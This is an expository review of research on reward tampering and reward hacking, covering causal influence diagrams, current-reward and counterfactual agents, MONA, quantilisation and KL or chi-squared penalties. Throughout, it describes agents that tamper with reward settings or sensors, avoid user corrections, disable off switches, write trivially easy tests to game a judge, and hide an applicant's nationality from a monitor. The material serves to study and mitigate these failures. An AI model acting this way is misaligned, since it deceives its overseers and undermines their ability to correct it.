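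The o3 results count against Turner's prediction that reward will not be a trained agent's main motive. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it cannot have both. The late version of o3 faced nearly this choice when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, and it kept its promise 91% of the time. The documents' frequent mention of honesty may explain part of that figure, since the early version kept its promise 76% of the time under the same conditions. It would not explain why the late version broke its promise much more often than the early one when the documents reversed the grader's preference.

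Turner's own mechanism can account for this. It predicts that an agent will come to pursue reward if thoughts about reward already guide its actions when the reward arrives. A robot that starts with no knowledge has no such thoughts, but a language model has read about graders, tests and reinforcement learning before its first reward, and it may reason about them while it works. Turner did not analyse this case in the essay, and in 2025 acknowledged overlooking that pretraining makes such thoughts possible early and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

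Such models may also pursue something close to reward rather than reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. The two would behave alike while being graded, but the second would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it. An agent with no interest in reward might also tamper with the reward process. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner contributed to the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

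## Agents designed to have no reason to tamper

Designers can try to stop an agent from tampering with its reward process by isolating or encrypting that process. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They look instead for designs that give agents nothing to gain by tampering, however capable the agents become. They diagram what affects the agent's reward, then change what the agent maximizes until tampering no longer helps.

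### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes and arrows. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are the rewards it maximizes, and round nodes are everything else that matters, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means the agent knows the node's value when it decides.

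An agent can have a reason to influence a variable X only if the diagram has a path that follows the arrows from a decision through X to a reward. Without such a path, either the agent's decisions do not affect X or X does not affect the reward, so influencing X cannot be an instrumental goal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that when there is a single decision, no sharper test is possible from the diagram alone, because wherever such a path exists, some choice of probabilities gives the agent a reason to influence X. The same test applies to a formal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024).

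Suppose an algorithm recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its choice of posts can affect its reward by changing the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. For example, if emotional users click more predictably, the algorithm may have a reason to show posts that stir up strong emotions.

The designers can remove this path by rewarding the algorithm for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then does not increase the reward. The posts might still change them as a side effect, but the algorithm has no incentive to aim for that. The model must predict what the user would click on with their original opinions. Training it on people whose opinions had already shifted would restore the path.

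If a variable X can affect reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to get better information from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses a fitness tracker to distinguish this from an incentive for control. An incentive to change the user's physical activity is for control, while an incentive to change the tracker's firmware is for information.

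The agent has no reason to tamper if the diagram lacks the relevant path, but the presence of a path shows only that there could be a reason, not how strong it would be. The analysis also depends on the designers having drawn every arrow, because the agent could use an effect they overlooked.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the two reward settings wrongly favour rocks at first. They change if the agent passes the user, who corrects them, or if the agent switches them itself. The table shows what five kinds of agent do when the gridworld has one diamond and two rocks.

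| Agent | Reward function it uses to judge a plan | What it does | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Whichever is in force at each future step | Switches the diamond setting, brings everything | −1 |
| Current reward, foreseeing changes | The present one, but expects its later actions to follow later ones | Avoids the user, brings the rocks | −2 |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | The present one, for all its future actions | Passes the user, brings the diamond | 1 |
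| Direct learning | The intended one, as far as it can infer it | Visits the user, brings the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward | The one that a fixed safe policy would have led to | Predicts that this one rewards diamonds, brings the diamond | 1 |

The ordinary agent's first action can affect its later rewards through the settings. The designers want its actions to affect its rewards only through the positions of the rocks and diamonds.

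Everitt and colleagues trace a remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts what each plan would do to the world, but judges the result with the reward function it has now. Let S_t be the state at step t, θ_t the settings at that step and m the last step. An ordinary agent at step k maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; θ_t), summed over t = k + 1, …, m

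while an agent with the remedy maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; θ_k), summed over the same steps

The only difference is the subscript of θ. The agent can't change θ_k, because those settings were already in place when it decided. The next table shows the reward for one step once the objects are in the goal area.

| Plan | Judged by the settings at that time | Judged by the present settings |
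|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone, bring the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Set both to +1, bring everything | 3 | 1 |
| Pass the user, bring the diamond | 1 | −1 |

Switching the settings raises the observed reward to 3, but the diamond still counts against the agent under the present settings. The agent therefore prefers not to switch them.

This agent may later undo its own work. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, pass the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for the diamond. How it acts toward the user depends on whether it takes such reversals into account when planning.

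An agent that foresees changes to its settings predicts that after a correction it would fetch the diamond, which is worth −1 by its present settings, so it walks around the user. In the diagram, a path runs from its first action through the later settings to its later action, and then through the objects to the reward. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would want to preserve their goals for this reason. Such an agent doesn't switch the settings, but it protects whatever reward function it has, including a wrong one.

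The other version plans as if all its later actions would follow the present settings. It gains nothing by avoiding the user, so it takes the direct route, and the user corrects the settings on the way. It then judges its plans by the new settings and fetches the diamond. But it also has no reason to seek the user out, so the correction happens only because the user stands right next to the agent's starting square in the gridworld. If the user stood in a far corner, this agent would bring the rocks.

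The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The reward function gives no information about how the world will behave.
- The reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step, not on the settings in force then.

The version that foresees changes to its reward function needs all three, and the only reason it could then have to influence that function is to preserve it. The version that ignores changes needs only the first and the third, and then has no reason to influence its reward function.

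Everitt and colleagues point out that real systems could violate these assumptions. For example, if other parties can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The version that foresees changes may also change a setting just to see the user's reaction, if that reaction would reveal something useful.

The better version depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about losing the ability to correct it. The version that ignores changes to the reward function is also simpler to program, because it has to predict only states, while the other must also predict future reward functions and how it would act under each.

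### Ordinary algorithms that ignore interference

Some standard learning algorithms already ignore outside changes to their behaviour. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines what happens when an agent's chosen action is overridden, for example by a supervisor who stops it. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will then take the best available action. That calculation leaves out overrides, so the agent learns to behave as though nobody would intervene.

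Sarsa, another standard algorithm, ignores overrides as Q-learning does if it bases its estimate on the next action the agent chose. If it instead uses the action carried out after an override, the agent can have a reason to avoid overrides, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they collect, can even favour a policy that only looks harmless to an overseer who inspects it.

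Langlois and Everitt note that an agent that ignores interference also won't learn to avoid damaging itself. If a fall would break a robot's arm, Q-learning values the fall as if the arm would still work afterwards. Their results concern changes to actions, but Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may also naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some forms of Sarsa may naturally take them into account.

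### A test with neural networks

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging by present values into a method for agents that learn with neural networks. Their agent checks a new experience before learning from it whenever the reward differs noticeably from what its reward model predicted:

1. It makes two temporary copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
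2. It predicts how each copy would behave.
3. It scores both with its present reward model and its present estimates of long-run value.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

In their version of rocks and diamonds, each diamond gives a reward of 1 per step and each rock gives −1, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock to 10. An ordinary agent learned to exploit this. The agent with the check discards the experience because a copy trained on the inflated reward starts pushing rocks, which the current reward model still scores badly. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

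If the agent's estimate of a policy's true performance is never off by more than ε, the check guarantees that the agent rejects every experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. For example, if ε = 1 and the copies' true scores would be 10 without the experience and 7.5 with it, the first estimate is at least 9 and the second at most 8.5, so the agent rejects the experience. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many small losses could still add up.

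The agent first needs examples free of hacking, because otherwise its reward model can't distinguish progress from exploitation. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these examples in a safe copy without the switch. In one gridworld, 300 training steps in this copy were enough, but without any, the agent hacked as much as an ordinary one. For the robot tasks, they used random movements, which rarely triggered the fault.

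Much of the benefit may come from these clean examples. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and froze the reward model after the initial training, the agent still did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Performance collapsed where the frozen model had errors. The check made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

Unlike in the original rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent in this test has learned the right reward before it meets the switch. An agent that began by valuing rocks would probably reject the experiences that could correct it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial reward model can entrench bad preferences.

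### Learning a reward that the agent cannot steer

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function accepts corrections but never plans for them. It would be more useful if it looked for guidance when unsure what people wanted. But an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it may steer the learning towards whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer determines which career will count as success. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward by 1, because that would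 still leave 9 instead of 1.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. Preventing this does not remove every reason to tamper. For example, suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game. The agent will earn reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will swap, because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one.

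The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable. The reward function then depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is everything the agent has done and seen, μ is a possible world, and R is a possible reward function. The agent's actions can affect what it learns about which world it is in, but not which reward function belongs to each world. In the example, the process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, since asking either one reveals the same fact.

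Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by replacing its result with the one it would have produced if the agent had behaved differently. Suppose an agent's instructions are to maximize the reward described in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that description itself. If the instructions refer instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't change which reward the agent is supposed to maximize.

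Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. The agent earns 10 for taking the money if banking is the right career, earns 1 for taking the stethoscope if medicine is, and loses 0.1 for each step. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and gives each career half weight if it asks neither. The counterfactual learner adopts the answer it would have heard if it had walked straight to the mother. The researchers also used that answer as the standard of correctness.

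| Answers the parents would give | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its reward by the correct standard | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

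In the first case, the ordinary learner wastes steps on a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer would lower its reward. In the third, it can't predict either answer, but it chooses the more convenient source. The father's answer is wrong in the two of four combinations where the parents disagree.

### Direct learning and counterfactual rewards

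Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable learner. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward itself and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent watches a supervisor's actions, is one such method. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(intended reward | data) ∝ P(data | intended reward) × P(intended reward)

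Suppose the agent in the gridworld initially thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and believes that the user's settings are right 95% of the time. If the user sets them to reward diamonds, the agent becomes 95% sure that diamonds are the goal. If the agent switches the settings itself, it learns nothing about what the user wants and still considers both goals equally likely. It therefore visits the user as soon as possible and leaves the settings alone.

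This works only if the agent's comparison of plans accounts for what it will learn later. An agent that judged every plan by its current best guess would behave like the current-reward agent that ignores changes, and would have no reason to make a visit.

The weak point is the 95% figure, which the designers have to supply because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't check the figure against experience. If they mistakenly told the agent that the user's settings were right only half the time, it would ignore every correction. Designers can derive such figures by assuming that users act more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't hold for data the agent has tampered with.

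The counterfactual design avoids this problem. The designers specify a safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if it had followed that policy, then maximizes that function in the real world. It can learn from experience how the user responds, if the user would respond the same way in both situations. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. If the agent breaks a vase on its way to the diamond and the user adds a penalty for breakages, the penalty may not count, because an agent that stayed beside the user would not have broken the vase.

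Under assumptions like those for the current-reward agents, the agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback in both designs is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, because it leads the agent to ask the user questions. However, Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent could also interrogate the user forcefully. An honest answer given under pressure is still informative, so the agent's objective does not penalize pressure unless the agent has already learned the user's wishes about such treatment.

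Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore has to be right from the start, including its definitions of what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, an agent that learns in one of these ways but ignores possible changes to the learning process. It would plan for what the user might tell it, and if the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process without the agent resisting.

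### Rewarding the whole history or the agent's beliefs

These designs protect the reward function but not its input. In the second version of the gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function would still add them, because that function counts any diamonds that appear in view.

One solution is to base the reward on the whole history of the agent's observations and actions. That history includes the agent's visit to the square that adds fake diamonds, so the reward need not depend only on what the camera shows afterwards. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function could give reward only as long as the agent follows that policy, which in the gridworld means stepping up, then right, then stopping. But designers who knew the right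 policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it, and the argument provides no way to find one.

Bill Hibbard proposed a different solution, in which the agent is rewarded according to what it believes about the world. The reward would depend on how many diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area, not how many it sees. An agent that has added fake diamonds to its view can remember doing so, much as a person wearing a virtual-reality headset still knows which room they are in.

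The agent's beliefs come from the model it uses to predict its future observations. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake diamond. To predict what the agent will then see, the model must track the real diamonds. If the fakes could never come off, the agent's future observations might not depend on the real diamonds, and accurate prediction would be less likely to require representing the real diamonds.

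A belief-based reward creates a new target for tampering, the predictive model. Ordinary learning might also change the model. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first format would then reward the opposite behaviour. As with changes to the reward function, an agent that foresees these changes may resist them, while one that ignores them has no reason to influence the model, provided the model is private and the reward function stays fixed.

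The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can get reward by entering situations that produce those beliefs. This condition is hard to meet for a neural network, whose beliefs are thousands of unlabeled numbers.

The method that Opryshko and colleagues tested depends heavily on the agent's model. In the tomato-watering gridworld, where a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, the method worked only when they gave the agent a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. The agent therefore did not have to learn to tell appearance from reality, which is the hard part of the problem.

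### Misspecified rewards and missing world models

None of these designs helps designers choose what to reward. If the user in the gridworld mistakenly set the agent to collect rocks, the agent that ignores changes would collect rocks without tampering. Everitt and colleagues say their work leaves open how to specify a good reward function. Opryshko and colleagues likewise expect their check to fail in CoastRunners, because a reward model trained to reward hitting the targets would give a high score to circling to hit them. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) also separates the two problems, proposing better reward specification to address misspecified rewards and agents that cannot control their reward signals to address wireheading.

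Most of the designs also need an explicit model of the world. The current-reward agents must predict the states that each plan leads to, and the counterfactual agent must predict what would have happened under a policy it never followed. Many reinforcement learning systems make no such predictions and only strengthen whatever behavior earned reward. Everitt and colleagues say that an important next step is to turn their designs into practical algorithms. They also assume that the agent maximizes what its designers chose, which Turner disputes in his account of training.

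### Training on one step at a time

The method in *MONA* needs no explicit world model and works with the usual ways of training language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so an early action that sets up a later exploit becomes more likely. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward r and an overseer's approval a:

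π(s) = argmax over actions x of [ r(s, x) + a(s, x) ]

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the outcome. Training accounts for long-term effects only through this estimate. In the diagram, an ordinary agent's action has paths through every later state to every later reward. A MONA agent's action has paths only to the immediate reward and the approval, so training gives the agent no reason to prepare an exploit for later.

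In the grid world with the camera, the agent gains 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. Suppose the honest plan takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera to score twice takes 25. The totals are 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for moving a box in front of the camera, as it does for any other step, and the overseer has no reason to approve of that move.

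*MONA* also tested a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on programming tasks in which it first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests it had never seen. With MONA and the same rewards, its measured reward was lower and its code was better. The model had been told to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which may have affected what it learned.

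In their second experiment, on loan applications, an ordinarily trained model hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. An applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so using the hidden signal could raise the reward substantially. To confirm that the model was using it, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained model's decisions changed with it, while the MONA model's did not. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty was probably not why the model hid it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

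### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has a reason to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action sound good. The researchers argue that single-step exploits are usually easier to detect, and that designers should make the steps small enough to evaluate. MONA also cannot rule out longer exploits, since an agent may stumble on one in which every step looks good at the time.

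The protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the safest version, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This rules out plans that the overseer could understand but not carry out, so the researchers usually prefer the overseer to judge how useful the step would be if the agent continued the task. The overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the exploit without understanding it. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the actual result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

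How well a MONA agent performs depends on the overseer's foresight. The researchers proved that the method finds the best policy if the overseer has perfect foresight, and that an agent whose approval is based on an expert's policy does at least as well as the expert. With a real overseer, the agent won't learn a strategy if the overseer can't see its value, even if the strategy is good. For example, AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way.

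Designers can recover some performance by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. In the grid world with poor approval, an agent with a very short horizon failed the task, one with a somewhat longer horizon did it as intended, and one with a still longer horizon blocked the camera. Researchers can easily find the range of horizons that works in a grid world because they know what blocking the camera looks like. This would be much harder if they could not recognise the exploit, which is the situation MONA is meant for.

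Because of this drawback, the researchers advised developers in January 2025 not to train current systems with MONA, and to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They warned that training an agent against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor can't detect.

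Heath's test of learned approval shows how hard it is to replace a perfect overseer. The approval was the difference between two simple classifiers' estimates, one of the chance of intended behaviour and the other of the chance of hacking. Heath cautions that even the best agent, which never blocked the camera, failed at the task so often that it had little opportunity to hack. It is therefore unclear from this run whether the approval was safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything.

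## Limiting how far a corrupt reward shapes behaviour

Designers can limit the damage from a corrupt reward even when they don't know whether the reward function, a sensor or the agent itself is at fault. They can make the agent pursue reward less single-mindedly, keep its behaviour close to behaviour they already trust, or restrict what it learns from suspicious rewards.

### Choosing at random among good options

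Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016, and Everitt and colleagues applied it to corrupt rewards a year later. Their quantilising agent walks at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, a threshold the designers set. It goes to that state and stays there.

In the ten-room example, a threshold of 0.55 leaves rooms 6 to 10. If rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt, the true rewards of these five rooms are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The quantilising agent averages 0.62, so its regret is 0.38, compared with 0.9 for an agent that goes straight to room 10. Quantilisation therefore reduces the loss from corruption, but it gives up some reward if every reading is correct. In that case the quantilising agent averages 0.8 and has a regret of 0.2, while the agent that goes straight to room 10 has none.

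Everitt and colleagues proved a general bound under their assumptions of limited corruption and an easy environment. Suppose that none of the |S| states is certified as safe and at most q are corrupt.

1. Let n be the number of states that pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case these have a true reward of 0. The others have a true reward of at least δ. On average, the agent earns at least δ(1 − q/n) per step.
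2. In an easy environment, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ, so n is at least (1 − δ)|S|. (Corruption may hide some good states, but a corrupt state that hides a good reward can't also pose as a good one, and the bound still holds.)
3. The agent therefore earns at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)) on average.
4. A higher δ makes the passing states better but also fewer, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives an average of at least (1 − √(q/|S|))².

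No agent can earn more than 1 per step, so the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Corrupt states | Best threshold | States that pass, at least | Average regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 25 (4%) | 0.80 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 2 in 10 (20%) | 0.55 | 45% | 0.69 |

The two Bayesian agents can have a regret of 0.999 when only two of 1,000 states are corrupt, so the improvement is large when corruption is rare. But the bound is an average over the agent's random choice of state. The agent chooses once and stays there, so with one corrupt state in 25, up to one agent in five could spend all its time in the corrupt state.

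Everitt and colleagues compare quantilisation to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling protects against someone who deliberately supplies one of the slow lists. Choosing states at random helps for a similar reason, because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a reward-seeking agent prefers. It would gain nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random.

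### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

Many learning algorithms already act at random some of the time. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it values most, but with a small probability ε it takes a random action. A soft-max agent can take any action, but is more likely to take those it values more highly.

Suppose a robot has 100 actions. One leads to a good room, where the true and observed rewards are both 0.9. The other 99 lead to a corrupt room, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An ε-greedy agent prefers the corrupt room, and 99% of its random actions lead there too. A soft-max agent does no better, because it gives each of the 99 actions a slightly higher probability than the good one. A quantilising agent chooses between the two rooms rather than among the 100 actions, so it picks the good room half the time and has an average regret of 0.45.

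The same difficulty arises when an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place and has to choose between whole policies. If many routes pass through one corrupt state, a random choice among high-scoring policies will usually pick one of those routes. Everitt and colleagues therefore group policies by where their reward comes from. They measure each state's contribution by multiplying the share of time the policy spends there by the state's observed reward. If a policy circles through four states with rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, each of the two rewarding states contributes ¼. The general agent assigns separate sets of these contributing states to different policies, picks a state at random from all the sets, and follows the policy it belongs to. A policy that draws its reward from many states is then more likely to be chosen, and it would take many faults to corrupt all of its reward.

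This general agent must evaluate every possible policy, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee also weakens if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states. Everitt and colleagues speculate that it would help in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more. The agent could give up that much observed reward and choose among many winning routes. Avoiding wireheading might require giving up far more observed reward, but policies that lead to wireheading may also be rarer.

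### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table shows average true reward per step.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
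|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (ε-greedy) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents earned far more with two or four goal tiles, but their results varied widely from run to run, as expected of agents that each make a single random choice.

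The three thresholds should have made no difference, because the goal tiles and the corrupt tile pass all of them and empty tiles pass none. With g goal tiles, choosing among the passing tiles with equal probability gives an average true reward of 0.9 × g/(g + 1), which is 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for one, two and four goal tiles. An average over 100 runs varies by about 0.04 by chance. Chance could explain the differences between these expected values and all six results for two and four goal tiles, so the 0.765 is not evidence that a threshold of 0.8 works best.

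Chance can't explain the results for one goal tile. An average true reward of 0.378 is plausible, but 0.133 and 0.049 are about seven and nine standard errors below the expected 0.45. Observed and true rewards differ only on the corrupt tile, by exactly 1, so subtracting the average true reward from the average observed reward gives the share of time spent on that tile. This share was 46%, 81% and 93% for the three thresholds, whereas choosing equally between the goal tile and the corrupt tile would give 50%. Everitt and colleagues do not explain this. The program may not have chosen tiles as the definition specifies. With a threshold of 0.2, its average observed reward was 0.838, although an agent that stays on a goal tile or the corrupt tile would observe at least 0.9.

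The experiment also shows how much quantilisation depends on having many good options. With four goal tiles, five of the 25 tiles pass, just enough for the calculation behind the 0.36 bound. With one goal tile, only two pass, so the bound doesn't apply, and even an agent that followed the definition exactly would end up on the corrupt tile half the time.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A language model has far too many possible answers to try each one and pick from the best. Developers instead often penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

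KL = Σ π(x) log( π(x)/π₀(x) ), summed over the answers x

Training then maximizes the average observed reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward U:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(U(x)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives a certain faulty answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward for it is 2 higher than for any other answer. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained model gives the faulty answer about 0.07% of the time; with β = 0.2, about 69%. A strong penalty keeps such errors rare, but it also stops the model from learning good answers that the reference model seldom gives.

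### Which penalty gives a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, examined when such a penalty protects the true reward. They assume that the observed reward, or proxy, correlates with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. The two may differ by any amount in situations it rarely reaches. In a traffic simulator, for instance, a high average speed goes with short journey times as long as people drive normally. Self-driving cars that learned to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic flow freely while other cars waited indefinitely.

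Let P be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and T its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

T ≥ (1/r) × ( P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the old policy's, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1. The inequality follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and an unrelated remainder. The remainder can add at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the gain, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

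If r = 0.8, P = 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If the policy had to move further to reach the same proxy reward, so that χ² = 9, the bound is negative and the true reward may have fallen. Designers can use the theorem to identify when an improvement in the proxy is too large for error alone to explain, although it does not guarantee that a better policy exists. To use it, they must estimate r, which requires knowing the true reward in at least some cases.

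Unlike the √χ² penalty, the usual penalty in language model training measures distance by KL divergence, which grows slowly as the policy shifts towards actions the reference policy rarely took. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in a thousand attempts and the new model gives it half the time. The KL divergence is then about 2.8 and √χ² is about 16. If the reference model gives the answer only once in a million attempts, KL rises to 6.2 and √χ² rises to 500.

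The usual penalty also compares the actions the two policies choose in each state, but not how often they reach each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, but drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing how often states are reached for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for agents that take many steps.

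The next table shows the median true reward from five runs in each of five environments. For the language model, a smaller reward model provided the proxy reward and a larger one provided the true reward. The gridworld was a version of the tomato-watering test.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
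| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its reference policy. The usual KL penalty prevented the collapse but barely improved performance in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength in each case. A developer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess that strength. Computing χ² over states is also harder, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a separate network to estimate it.

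### Rare errors of enormous size

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the observed reward into true value and error, and examined how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. It falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, which makes extreme errors more common.

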